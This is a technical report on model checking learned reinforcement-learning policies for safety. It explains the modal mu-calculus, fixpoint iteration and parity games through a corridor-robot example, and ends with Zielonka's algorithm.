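# Proving that a learned policy never reaches an unsafe state: the modal mu-calculus, parity games and neural networks

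## What is to be proved: a policy, its environment and the unsafe states

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system has a given property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field in the early 1980s. Hardware and software companies later adopted it to check circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recount in *Model Checking* (2009). In one form of model checking, the property is a formula in a logic called the modal mu-calculus. A program converts the model and the formula into a parity game, a two-player game on a graph, and which player wins shows whether the model has the property.

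Designers of circuits and protocols write down what each part should do, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such description. During training it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to collect more reward. The finished rule is usually stored in the weights of a neural network and can't simply be read from them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for such rules a major barrier to deploying them in safety-critical work such as driving and energy systems. A proof that the agent never enters an unsafe state would be one such guarantee. Whether model checking can supply that proof depends first on exactly what must be proved.

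### States, actions and the closed loop

A transition system is a set of states, with labels on the states and arrows from each state to those that may come next. In *Transition Systems*, Katoen (2007) writes it as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states, Act the set of actions, and → the set of triples (s, a, s′) such that action a may lead from s to s′. I is the set of initial states, AP a set of basic statements such as "safe", and L the function that gives the statements true in each state. A state may be the colour of a traffic light, or the values of all a program's variables and the point the program has reached. A run starts in an initial state and follows arrows, either forever or until it reaches a state that no arrow leaves. A state is reachable if some run passes through it.

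Two arrows for the same action may leave the same state. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it is useful because the modeller does not have to model everything (Tripakis, 2019, *Transition systems*). For example, an engineer who cannot predict the friction of a floor can draw one arrow for each distance the robot might slide, without knowing how often each slide occurs.

An environment model describes what can happen after each action in each state. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes and any memory it has. A policy can be a lookup table, or a neural network that uses sensor readings to score every action, with the agent taking the highest-scoring one.

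Running the policy in the environment model gives the closed loop. In state s the agent receives an observation O(s), and the policy π returns the action π(O(s)). The closed loop has an arrow from s to s′ exactly when the environment model allows a move from s to s′ under that action. If the policy has memory, each state of the closed loop consists of an environment state and a memory state. In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper distinguish open systems, whose behaviour depends on interaction with something outside them, from closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. An environment model by itself is open because its actions come from outside. Running the policy closes the system, because the policy supplies the actions and the model's arrows already include the environment's choices.

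Work on reinforcement learning usually also puts probabilities on the arrows, which makes the environment model a Markov decision process. Fixing a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state turns this process into a Markov chain, as Gross et al. (2026) explain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on checking learned policies for bridge maintenance, builds the chain by the same substitution of π(O(s)) for the action. Keeping only the arrows with probability above zero and erasing the numbers gives the closed loop as a plain transition system.

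### A robot in a corridor

A small example can illustrate the whole argument. A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and starts in cell 0. Cell 4 is a pit, labelled "unsafe". Its only arrow loops back to itself, because a robot that falls in stays there. The action "right" moves the robot one or two cells toward cell 4, but never past it, and the environment chooses which. The action "left" moves the robot back one cell, or leaves it in place if it is already in cell 0.

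Policy A goes right in cells 0 and 1 and left in cells 2 and 3. Policy B differs only in cell 2, where it goes right.

| Cell | "Right" leads to | "Left" leads to | Closed loop of policy A | Closed loop of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (pit) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The graph of policy A's closed loop has arrows from 0 to 1 and 2, from 1 to 2 and 3, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2. The pit, cell 4, has an arrow only to itself, and no arrow from another cell enters it. The robot leaves cell 0 on its first move and then moves among cells 1, 2 and 3 for ever. Policy B replaces the arrow from 2 to 1 with arrows from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. If the robot slides two cells on each of its first two moves, it goes from 0 to 2 and then into the pit at 4.

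The corridor also shows why checking the policy one decision at a time is not enough. Many verification tools work this way, and Marzari and colleagues regard them as the most mature class of tools for learned policies. Such a tool needs no model of the environment. It takes a set of inputs, for instance all the laser readings within a noise bound of "obstacle straight ahead", and tries to prove that the network never outputs "forward" for any of them. In the corridor, the natural rule to check is that the policy never goes right from cell 3, the cell beside the pit. Both policies obey this rule, but policy B still falls into the pit from cell 2. The proof must therefore cover whole runs: for every initial state s₀ and every time t ≥ 0, the state sₜ reached by the closed loop is not unsafe.

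### Every run, or a sample of runs

The usual way to gain confidence in a policy is to run it and watch what it does. The tool *MDPFuzz*, for example, treats the policy as a black box and checks whether it reaches abnormal or dangerous states. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this and several other tools that search for failures. Any failure they find is real, at least in the simulator, but if they find none, the policy could still fail in a run they didn't try.

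Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) estimates how long it would take to exhaustively test a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The only alternative he saw was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and reason from its structure.

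Model checking searches states, whereas a tester samples runs. The corridor has infinitely many runs but only five states, and a run that returns to a cell has the same possible continuations as before. For policy A, the search starts with cell 0, adds cells 1 and 2, then adds cell 3, and then finds no new cells, so it has covered every run, however long. For policy B, the search adds cell 4 on its second step and returns the path 0, 2, 4 as a counterexample.

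Now suppose the robot slides two cells on only one in a hundred rightward moves. In a ten-move test of policy B, the robot falls into the pit about 4 percent of the time, so a tester who runs ten such tests has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no fall. The search gives the same result however rare the slide is.

*Introduction* (Katoen, 2007), the opening lecture of the same course, gives a less obvious example. Three processes share a number x, which starts at 0. One process adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and a third sets x to 0 if x equals 200. The model checker SPIN found a run in which x falls below 0, even though these checks seem to keep it between 0 and 200. The adding process brings x to 200, and the subtracting process checks that x is above 0. Before it can subtract, the third process resets x to 0, and the subtraction then takes x to −1. The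 error occurs hundreds of steps into the run and only when the processes take turns in that order, so a tester could easily miss it.

A weakness of model checking, however, is that it examines a model of the system, while a test can examine the system itself. Katoen therefore calls testing an essential complement.

### Never, eventually and rarely

"The robot never enters the pit" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "The robot eventually visits cell 3" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined them formally in *Defining Liveness*. A property P is a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such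 a beginning a bad prefix. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P.

Policy B's path 0, 2, 4 is a bad prefix, meaning that the run has broken the safety property whatever happens next. A violation of liveness has no such prefix. Under policy A the robot may go 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on for ever, if the environment always moves it a single cell, and never visit cell 3. But an observer could never rule out the visit, since the next move from cell 1 might be a slide. The two kinds of property also need different proofs. In the mu-calculus, as *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023) points out, safety corresponds to greatest fixpoints and liveness to least ones, where a fixpoint is a set of states that a given operation maps to itself.

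A policy can be safe without being useful. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes that a program that does nothing satisfies every safety requirement. Similarly, a robot that always goes left will end up in cell 0 and stay there forever, safe but useless. A certificate of safety is therefore no evidence that the policy does its job. Many requirements that something happen "eventually" can become safety properties once they are given a deadline. For example, "an answer arrives within two seconds" is a safety property because two seconds without an answer refute it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement such as "reach cell 3 without ever touching the pit" splits into a part of each kind.

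"Never" is also stronger than "with small probability". In a finite model with fixed probabilities, an unsafe state has probability zero exactly when no path leads to it, because the probability of any finite path is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is therefore positive. A search for paths can thus settle whether the probability is zero without using the transition probabilities. For example, policy A's chance of falling is zero whether the robot slides on 1% of its moves or 50%.

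Under policy B, the risk at a single step understates the risk over a long run. If the chance of a slide is one in a hundred, each decision in cell 2 carries a 1 percent risk of a fall. A robot that survives goes to cell 3 and comes straight back, so it takes the same risk every second move. The chance of surviving n decisions in cell 2 is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below one half at the 69th decision and tends to zero, so a fall is practically certain in the long run.

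An engineer may still accept a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as one in a million over the life of the machine. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends Alpern and Schneider's definitions of safety and liveness to trees of possible runs with probabilities on the branches, and some such bounds are safety properties under the extended definitions. For example, requiring "a holds until b happens" to have probability at most 0.5 is a safety property, because any tree that exceeds the bound does so at some finite depth. If the probability must instead be less than 0.5, the requirement is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because the probability can approach 0.5 without reaching it at any finite depth. This report concerns the stricter certificate that no run reaches an unsafe state.

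### The argument for a certificate

Suppose a model checker has searched the closed loop and found no path to an unsafe state. It follows that the agent will never enter an unsafe state only if certain premises hold. Sifakis, in his part of Clarke and colleagues' lecture, divides algorithmic verification into three tasks: specifying the requirements, building models that faithfully represent the system, and developing algorithms that scale. For a learned policy, it helps to use a finer division into five premises.

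1. A finite list contains every state of the closed loop, or covers them all with entries that each stand for a set of states. This guarantees that an exhaustive search comes to an end, and it is the premise that someone denies who objects that learned policies have no finite state space.

2. Whoever builds the closed loop knows exactly which action the policy takes in each state. This fixes which arrows stay in the graph, and a single wrong entry, for cell 2, is all that separates policy A from policy B.

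3. The model contains every transition the world can make. This carries the result over from the model to the world; arrows that the world never uses can at worst cause a false alarm, while a missing arrow can hide an accident.

4. The label "unsafe" marks the states that are in fact unsafe. This connects the formula that the program checks with the harm that people want to prevent.

5. The time and memory at hand are enough to solve the resulting game. This turns an answer that exists in principle into one that somebody obtains, which is no formality: Katoen lists "out of memory" next to "satisfied" and "violated" as a possible outcome of a model-checking run.

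If all five premises hold and the search finds no path, the conclusion follows by logic alone, so anyone who doubts such a certificate must doubt at least one of the premises.

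## The modal mu-calculus and how it says "never unsafe"

"Never unsafe" is a claim about every state in a run, but a formula of modal logic can cover only a fixed number of moves. The operator □ means "in every next state", so safe ∧ □safe ∧ □□safe is true in a state if the robot is safe now, after one move and after two. Each further move needs another term, so no formula of this kind covers every move. The modal mu-calculus removes this limit. Kozen (1983) gave it its present form in *Results on the propositional mu-calculus*, and Walukiewicz, in *Completeness of Kozen’s Axiomatisation of the Propositional µ-Calculus*, describes it as modal logic plus an operator for least fixpoints.

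### Formulas as sets of states

Each formula stands for the set of states in which it is true. Bradfield and Walukiewicz, in *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, build formulas from labels, variables and a few operators. They put an action name on every □ and ◇, but in a closed loop the policy has already chosen the action, so plain □ and ◇ are enough.

| Formula | States in which it is true |
|---|---|
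| p | those with the label p |
| ¬p | those without the label p |
| α ∧ β | those where both α and β are true |
| α ∨ β | those where at least one of α and β is true |
| □α | those where α is true in every next state |
| ◇α | those where α is true in some next state |
| X | the set that the variable X stands for |
| μX.α | the least set X that equals the set for α |
| νX.α | the greatest set X that equals the set for α |

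Under policy B, for example, □safe is true in cells 0, 1 and 3. It is false in the pit and in cell 2, where a slide leads to the pit. The weaker ◇safe is true in cell 2 as well, because the robot might move only one cell.

A formula with a variable defines an operation on sets. Replacing X with a set T in safe ∧ □X gives the set of safe states whose arrows all lead into T. Under policy A, this operation has exactly two fixpoints (sets that it leaves unchanged), the empty set and {0, 1, 2, 3}. The empty set is a fixpoint because every cell has an outgoing arrow, and no arrow can lead into the empty set. So μX.(safe ∧ □X) is true nowhere and νX.(safe ∧ □X) is true in cells 0 to 3, which means policy A passes only with ν.

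Some operations on sets have no fixpoint. Taking the complement is one, since no set equals its own complement. Bradfield and Walukiewicz therefore allow ¬ in front of labels but never in front of variables. Every remaining operation is monotone, meaning that if T ⊆ T′, then the result for T is a subset of the result for T′.

A monotone operation F always has a greatest fixpoint. Let U be the union of all sets T with T ⊆ F(T). Each such T lies inside F(T), which lies inside F(U) because F is monotone, so U ⊆ F(U). Applying F to both sides gives F(U) ⊆ F(F(U)). F(U) is therefore one of the sets in the union, so F(U) ⊆ U, and the two are equal. Every other fixpoint also satisfies T ⊆ F(T) and so lies inside U. The same argument with the inclusions reversed gives the least fixpoint as the intersection of all sets T with F(T) ⊆ T.

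The ban on negated variables does not reduce what the logic can express. We can negate a whole formula by exchanging ∧ with ∨, □ with ◇ and μ with ν, and negating each label. For example, the negation of νX.(safe ∧ □X) is μX.(¬safe ∨ ◇X), which means "some run reaches a state that is not safe".

### Iterating the formula on the corridor

The formula νX.(safe ∧ □X) denotes the largest set of safe states whose next states all belong to the set. To find it, a program starts with the set of all states, applies the operation safe ∧ □X, and repeats with the result until nothing changes. Because the operation is monotone, the sets can only shrink, so a system with n states allows at most n rounds in which something changes. Every fixpoint lies inside the starting set and, by monotonicity, inside the set after each round, so the final set is the largest fixpoint.

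| Round | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 3} |
| 3 | no change | empty |

The first round removes the pit. Under policy A, no arrow from the other four cells leads there, so the iteration stops. Under policy B, the second round removes cell 2, because a single slide from there ends in the pit. The third round removes cells 0, 1 and 3, because each has an arrow to cell 2. In general, the states left after round k are those from which no run reaches an unsafe state within k − 1 moves.

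The iteration runs backward and determines safety for every state at once, whereas the forward search in the previous section checked only runs starting from cell 0. Starting from any of the four cells, policy A is safe and policy B is not.

On an infinite system the rounds may never end. For the safety formula, the states that survive all the finite rounds are still the right answer, because a run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many moves. Other formulas can need a further round after all the finite ones. Bradfield and Walukiewicz consider μX.□X, which means that every run ends, and a tree whose root has branches of length 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. Every run from the root ends, but there is no upper bound on their lengths, so the root enters the set only in the extra round. If the system has finitely many states, the rounds always end and no extra round is needed.

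### Formulas that look alike

If ◇ replaces □, the formula becomes νX.(safe ∧ ◇X), which means that at least one run stays safe forever. The iteration for policy B now stops at {0, 1, 2, 3}, because cell 2 still has its arrow to cell 3. A robot that never slides walks to cell 3 and then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and this one run is enough to satisfy the formula. An engineer who typed ◇ by mistake would therefore get a certificate for policy B, even though it can fall into the pit.

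Such slips are easy to make. Bradfield and Walukiewicz blame the compact syntax for the logic's slow acceptance, and they find formulas with more than two levels of alternation nearly incomprehensible. To help catch mistakes, two engineers can write the same requirement independently and use an algorithm to decide whether their formulas agree in every transition system, although this may take exponential time.

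"Every run reaches the goal" is μX.(goal ∨ □X). The program computes a least fixpoint by starting from the empty set and adding cells. With cell 2 as the goal, policy A gives {2}, then {2, 3}, then {1, 2, 3}, then {0, 1, 2, 3}. Cells enter in order of the most moves the robot can need to reach the goal, which is zero from cell 2, one from cell 3, two from cell 1 and three from cell 0. With cell 3 as the goal, the iteration stops at {3}, because the robot may move between cells 1 and 2 for ever.

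Replacing μ with ν in this formula would make it true in every cell, even the pit, because νX.(goal ∨ □X) also allows runs that never reach the goal. The least fixpoint rules out such runs by requiring the wait for the goal to end. "Never unsafe" uses ν because a safe robot may keep circling forever.

Some requirements need both, such as "some run visits the charger infinitely often", which is written νX.μY.◇((charger ∧ X) ∨ Y). The inner part, μY, requires that the robot can reach the charger in one or more moves, but finitely many. The outer part, νX, requires that it can do the same again from there, without end. After k outer rounds, the remaining states are those from which some run visits the charger at least k times, not counting the starting state.

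If the charger is in cell 3 and the robot follows policy A, the program sets X to all five cells and computes the inner fixpoint from the empty set, which gives {1}, then {0, 1, 2}, then {0, 1, 2, 3}. It takes this last set as the new X, repeats the inner computation, gets the same set and stops. The formula is true in cells 0 to 3 because of the cycle from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. If the charger is in cell 0 instead, the result is empty because no arrow leads back to that cell, even though the robot starts there.

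### Alternation depth

In the charger formula, the inner fixpoint contains X, the variable of the outer one, so the program must recompute the inner set whenever X changes. Alternation depth measures this dependence as the length of the longest chain of nested fixpoints that alternate between μ and ν, where each inner fixpoint depends on the variable of the one outside it. A formula without fixpoints has depth 0, the safety formula has depth 1, and the charger formula has depth 2.

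Nesting alone does not add depth. "Some run eventually stays at the charger for good" is μX.((νY.(charger ∧ ◇Y)) ∨ ◇X). The inner greatest fixpoint doesn't contain X, so the program can compute it once and then treat it as an ordinary label. The depth is therefore 1.

A formula can also have greater depth than its property needs. For example, "every run visits the charger infinitely often" can be written as νX.μY.□((charger ∧ X) ∨ Y), which has depth 2. It is equivalent to "from every reachable state, every run eventually reaches the charger", which can be written as νX.((μY.(charger ∨ □Y)) ∧ □X), with depth 1. However, "some run visits the charger infinitely often" cannot be written without alternation.

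Bradfield proved that, for every n, formulas of depth n + 1 can express properties that formulas of depth n cannot. The formulas that show this describe who wins a parity game, and they need more alternation when the game has more priorities. *Recent Results on the Modal µ-Calculus* (Lenzi, 2010) orders some familiar properties by depth. "True in all reachable states" takes one fixpoint, "infinitely often" takes one fixpoint inside another, and winning a parity game takes several.

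"Never unsafe" is Lenzi's first case, with one fixpoint, one □ and one label. The running time of every algorithm known to Bradfield and Walukiewicz grows exponentially with alternation depth. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of games to which parity games reduce. A safety certificate doesn't need such an algorithm, because a formula with only one fixpoint has no alternation.

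### Dead ends, lookalike systems and probabilities

□α is true in any state that has no next state, whatever α is, because there is no next state where α could fail. This is the right answer for a machine that has safely switched itself off, but it can be the wrong one if arrows are missing by mistake. Suppose the modeller of policy B forgets to describe what "right" does in cell 2. Cell 2 then has no arrows, so □X is true there for every X. The iteration stops at {0, 1, 2, 3}, and policy B passes because the model omits its one dangerous move.

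Adding ◇true to the formula catches this error. ◇true is true exactly in the states that have a next state, so νX.(safe ∧ ◇true ∧ □X) means "always safe and never stuck". On the faulty model the iteration gives {0, 1, 3} and then the empty set. The addition does not help if the modeller leaves out only the arrow from cell 2 to the pit, because every cell then still has a next state and policy B passes again. No formula can detect that missing arrow, since a formula's truth depends only on the arrows in the model. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the model contains every transition the world can make.

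Dead ends can also make a progress requirement true when it should be false. If the pit had no outgoing arrow, μX.(goal ∨ □X) would be true there. With cell 3 as the goal, it would also be true in every other cell under policy B, even though the robot can go from 0 to 2 to 4 without visiting cell 3. The loop on the pit prevents this.

The mu-calculus also cannot distinguish between states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and each can match every move of the other with a move to a bisimilar state. Bradfield and Walukiewicz show that bisimilar states satisfy the same mu-calculus formulas. Under policy A, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the only labels, cells 0 to 3 are all bisimilar to one another and to the state of a much smaller system, which has just one safe state with an arrow to itself. This is useful for a safety certificate because the small system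 can replace the large one without changing the answer.

The same theorem means that no formula can count next states or tell whether an arrow leads back to the same state. This is a problem when designing a controller that cannot observe everything. The controller must stay in the same internal state when an event it cannot observe happens, so the arrow for that event in its transition system must be a loop. Bradfield and Walukiewicz point out that the mu-calculus cannot express this requirement. Checking a finished policy avoids the problem, because the policy receives only the observation O(s) in the closed loop and cannot react to anything else.

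Whether a formula is true also doesn't depend on the probabilities on the arrows. Policy B satisfies the same formulas whether the robot slides once in a hundred moves or once in a million. This doesn't matter for "never unsafe", as the previous section showed, but it does matter for progress. Suppose that under policy A the robot slides on one in a hundred of its moves to the right. It then reaches cell 3 with probability one, yet "every run reaches cell 3" is false, because the graph still contains the endless run between cells 1 and 2. Expressing "with probability one" or "at most one in a million" requires one of the quantitative versions of the mu-calculus, which Bradfield and Walukiewicz mention among its extensions, or another probabilistic logic.

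### Comparison with LTL and CTL

Two older logics are easier to read than the mu-calculus. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a single run. G safe means the run is safe at every moment, and F goal means it reaches the goal at some moment. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. Computation tree logic, or CTL, puts A ("on all runs") or E ("on some run") in front of each such operator. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for checking programs, and in 1981 Clarke and Emerson introduced CTL. The table assumes that every state has a next state.

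| Requirement | Mu-calculus | CTL | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run reaches an unsafe state | νX.(safe ∧ □X) | AG safe | G safe |
| Some run stays safe for ever | νX.(safe ∧ ◇X) | EG safe | none |
| Every run reaches the goal | μX.(goal ∨ □X) | AF goal | F goal |
| The robot can always still get to the charger | νX.((μY.(charger ∨ ◇Y)) ∧ □X) | AG EF charger | none |
| Some run visits the charger infinitely often | νX.μY.◇((charger ∧ X) ∨ Y) | none | none |
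| The robot sends a report at every second moment | νX.(report ∧ □□X) | none | none |

An LTL checker can still decide the two requirements that begin with "some run". It checks the opposite requirement on all runs, and if that check fails, the run exists. For example, some run stays safe forever exactly when the system fails "every run reaches an unsafe state". Neither logic can express the requirement about reports, and neither can CTL*, which combines them. The mu-calculus formula for that requirement has alternation depth 1, so the additional power of the mu-calculus doesn't come from alternation alone.

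Every formula of CTL, LTL and CTL* has an equivalent in the mu-calculus. The translation from CTL is direct. For example, "on some run, α holds until β does" becomes μX.(β ∨ (α ∧ ◇X)). The length of the translated formula grows at most linearly, and it never needs alternation. LTL takes more work because the mu-calculus has no operator for "on every run". Bradfield and Walukiewicz first build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the LTL formula. They then write a fixpoint formula for "the automaton accepts some run" and negate it, which can give a formula exponentially longer than the original. Bradfield and Walukiewicz also cite a theorem about monadic second-order logic, a much richer language that can quantify over sets of states. The mu-calculus can express every property definable in that logic that does not distinguish between bisimilar states.

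An agent's specification seldom needs the full mu-calculus. CTL and LTL can both express "never enter an unsafe state", "reach the goal without touching the pit" and "answer every request within ten steps". The full calculus becomes useful before training has fixed the policy, when the question is whether the agent can keep choosing actions, in response to whatever the environment does, so that the resulting run meets some LTL requirement. Bradfield and Walukiewicz note that CTL* cannot express properties of this type.

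The mu-calculus is useful for checking a finished policy mainly because one method works for all these logics. The textbook chapter *The Modal Mu-Calculus* explains that people call the calculus the "backbone of temporal logics" because its fixpoints come with a general method for model checking by iteration, which programmers can adapt to each logic. An engineer can write AG safe, and the program can compute νX.(safe ∧ □X).

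## Turning the check into a parity game and solving it

Iterating over sets of states is enough to decide any mu-calculus formula on a finite system. A two-player game gives the same answer. It is useful because one solver can handle every formula and because the winner's strategy is evidence that someone else can check. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla connected the mu-calculus to parity games in 1991. With Prasad Sistla, they showed that checking a formula and solving a parity game are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Colin Stirling later described the game as an argument in which one player defends the formula and the other attacks it.

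### The rules

A position of the game is a pair (s, α), where s is a state and α is either the whole formula or one of its parts. Verifier tries to show that α is true in s, and Refuter tries to show that it is false. The form of α determines who moves.

| Form of α | Who chooses | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| p or ¬p | nobody | none: Verifier wins if α is true in s, and Refuter wins if not |
| β ∨ γ | Verifier | (s, β) or (s, γ) |
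| β ∧ γ | Refuter | (s, β) or (s, γ) |
| ◇β | Verifier | (s′, β), for some arrow from s to s′ |
| □β | Refuter | (s′, β), for some arrow from s to s′ |
| μX.β or νX.β | nobody | (s, β) |
| X | nobody | (s, μX.β) or (s, νX.β), whichever introduced X |

A player who has no move on their turn loses. For example, Refuter has no move at □β in a state without arrows, so Verifier wins. This agrees with the earlier rule that □β is true in a dead end.

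A play can go on forever, because reaching a variable sends the play back to the fixpoint formula that binds it. Each position therefore has a number, called its priority, which is used to determine who wins an infinite play. Variables bound by ν get even priorities, and variables bound by μ get odd ones. If an inner fixpoint depends on the variable of an outer one, the outer variable gets the higher priority. All other positions get priority 0. Verifier wins an infinite play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and Refuter wins if it is odd.

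Variables bound by ν get even numbers because ν allows endless repetition, and those bound by μ get odd numbers because μ forbids it. In the charger formula νX.μY.◇((charger ∧ X) ∨ Y), X gets 2 and Y gets 1. If the play returns to Y infinitely often but to X only finitely often, the robot eventually stops visiting the charger, and Refuter wins because the highest recurring number is 1. If the play also returns to X infinitely often, the robot visits the charger infinitely often, and the highest recurring number is 2, however many times Y occurs between visits.

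Strictly speaking, a play of a parity game never ends, so a program replaces each ending with a position whose only move leads back to itself. This position is numbered 0 if Verifier has won and 1 if Refuter has.

### The corridor as a game with 25 positions

The safety formula νX.(safe ∧ □X) has five subformulas, counting itself, and the corridor has five cells. This gives 25 positions.

| Position in cell s | Who chooses | Next position |
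|---|---|---|
| (s, νX.(safe ∧ □X)) | nobody | (s, safe ∧ □X) |
| (s, safe ∧ □X) | Refuter | (s, safe) or (s, □X) |
| (s, safe) | nobody | the same position, for ever |
| (s, □X) | Refuter | (s′, X), for some arrow from s to s′ |
| (s, X) | nobody | (s, νX.(safe ∧ □X)) |

The formula's only fixpoint is a ν, so X can have the number 0. The only position numbered 1 is (4, safe), because the pit is not safe. Refuter wins if and only if the play reaches that position.

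Under policy B, Refuter can do this from cell 0. At safe ∧ □X, Refuter chooses □X, because cell 0 is safe and choosing "safe" would lose. At □X, Refuter moves to cell 2, a two-cell slide. The play returns to the whole formula, and Refuter again chooses □X and moves to cell 4. Cell 4 is the pit, so Refuter now chooses "safe", which is false there. The play takes ten moves and passes through cells 0, 2 and 4, the same counterexample that the forward search found.

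The formula contains neither ∨ nor ◇, so Verifier has no decisions to make. Under policy A, Verifier wins from cell 0. The evidence for this win is the set of 20 positions that belong to cells 0 to 3. All six arrows from these cells lead back into them, so Refuter can never reach the pit. Refuter can either choose "safe" in a safe cell or choose □X forever, and loses either way.

Policy B leaves Verifier with only four winning positions, the pairs (s, safe) for cells 0 to 3. Refuter wins the other 21.

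The policy is fixed before the game begins, so neither player chooses between left and right. Refuter chooses how far the robot slides in this game because the formula requires every run to be safe. If the formula is νX.(safe ∧ ◇X) instead, it requires only that some run be safe, and Verifier chooses the slides. Under policy B, Verifier can then win by always moving from cell 2 to cell 3. The players' roles therefore depend on the formula, and Verifier should not be equated with the agent or Refuter with the environment. Engineers also use a different kind of game, in which the agent does choose its actions, to restrict what a policy may do.

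### Why the winner settles the formula

If the formula is true in the starting state, Verifier can keep the current subformula true throughout the play. When β ∨ γ is true, at least one side is true, and Verifier chooses a true side. When ◇β is true, some arrow leads to a state where β is true, and Verifier follows that arrow. Refuter's choices also keep the subformula true, since both sides of a true β ∧ γ are true, and when □β is true, β is true in every next state. Verifier therefore never reaches a false label.

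This settles every play that ends, but an infinite play could still break the rule about odd numbers. Verifier can avoid this by using the rounds of the fixpoint iteration. For "every run reaches the goal", μX.(goal ∨ □X), under policy A with the goal in cell 2, the cells entered the set in the order 2, 3, 1, 0, one per round. Every cell except the goal has arrows only to cells that entered in earlier rounds. So each return to X brings the play to a cell with a smaller round number, and the robot reaches the goal after at most three returns.

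With the goal in cell 3, Refuter can win from cell 0 by moving the robot back and forth between cells 1 and 2. If Verifier chooses "goal" in either cell, the label is false and Verifier loses at once. Otherwise the play keeps returning to X forever, and Refuter wins because the number of X is 1.

A formula with several nested fixpoints needs one round number for each μ. Each return to an inner μ lowers its round number, and only a return to a fixpoint outside it can raise that number again. If the highest priority that recurs forever were odd, then from some point on the round number of some μ would fall infinitely often and never rise, which is impossible.

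If the formula is false, its negation is true, and negating a formula swaps the two players' roles. Refuter can then use Verifier's method on the negated formula. For policy B and the safety formula, Refuter always moves to a cell that left the set in an earlier round, which produces the path 0, 2, 4. The round number counts how many moves away an unsafe cell is, so a counterexample found this way is as short as possible.

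### Strategies without memory

From each position in a parity game, exactly one player can force a win. That player can do so with a positional strategy, which is a table with one move for each position where the player chooses, so the moves don't need to depend on what happened earlier in the play. This theorem is called positional determinacy.

Positional strategies make good evidence because they are finite and can be checked in polynomial time. Given a table of Verifier's moves, a checking program deletes every Verifier move that is not in the table, so that only Refuter still has choices. The table wins from the starting position exactly when Refuter cannot reach a cycle whose highest number is odd. For each odd number p, the program keeps only the reachable positions numbered p or less and searches for a cycle through a position numbered p.

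Finding the table is harder. If Verifier has 100 positions with two moves each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables.

An engineer who doesn't trust a large model checker can therefore check its answer with a much smaller program. For policy A, that program only has to confirm that cells 0 to 3 are safe, that they include the starting cell, and that the six arrows leaving them lead only to cells in the same set. For policy B, the evidence is a run that the engineer can replay in a simulator. In games with more priorities, the evidence can be a progress measure, which labels positions so that a program can check a win one position at a time.

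### Zielonka's algorithm

Wiesław Zielonka's recursive algorithm finds the winner at every position, along with a positional strategy for each player. Its main operation is computing attractors. A player's attractor of a set T is the set of positions from which that player can force the play into T. A program computes it by starting with T and repeatedly adding positions where the player has a move into the set, and positions where all the opponent's moves lead into it, until no more can be added.

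Suppose the highest number in the game is even, so Verifier wins if it occurs infinitely often. If it is odd, the players swap roles in the following steps.

1. Compute Verifier's attractor of the positions with the highest number. Call it A and set it aside.
2. Solve the rest of the game, which no longer contains the highest number, with the same algorithm.
3. If Refuter wins nowhere in the rest, then Verifier wins the entire game. Whenever the play enters A, Verifier forces it to a position with the highest number. If the play enters A only finitely often, it eventually stays in the rest, where Verifier wins anyway.
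4. If Refuter wins on some set W in the rest, then Refuter also wins on W in the entire game, because Verifier cannot escape from W into A. Any position with such an escape would already have been part of A. Refuter therefore wins on the whole of Refuter's attractor of W. Remove that attractor and start again with what is left.

The charger formula shows both outcomes. To keep the example short, we merge all the positions of a cell into one, give the charger's cell the number 2 and every other cell the number 1, and let Verifier choose the arrows. Under policy A with the charger in cell 3, Verifier's attractor of cell 3 first gains cell 1, then cells 0 and 2. This leaves only the pit, where Refuter wins. Refuter's attractor of the pit is just the pit, because no other cell is forced into it. The algorithm removes the pit and runs again on cells 0 to 3. Verifier's attractor of cell 3 now covers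 all four cells, so Verifier wins them all.

When the charger is in cell 0, no arrow leads to it, so Verifier's attractor is cell 0 alone. The remaining cells all have the number 1, so Refuter wins them. Both arrows from cell 0 lead to those cells, so Refuter's attractor also includes cell 0, and Refuter wins everywhere.
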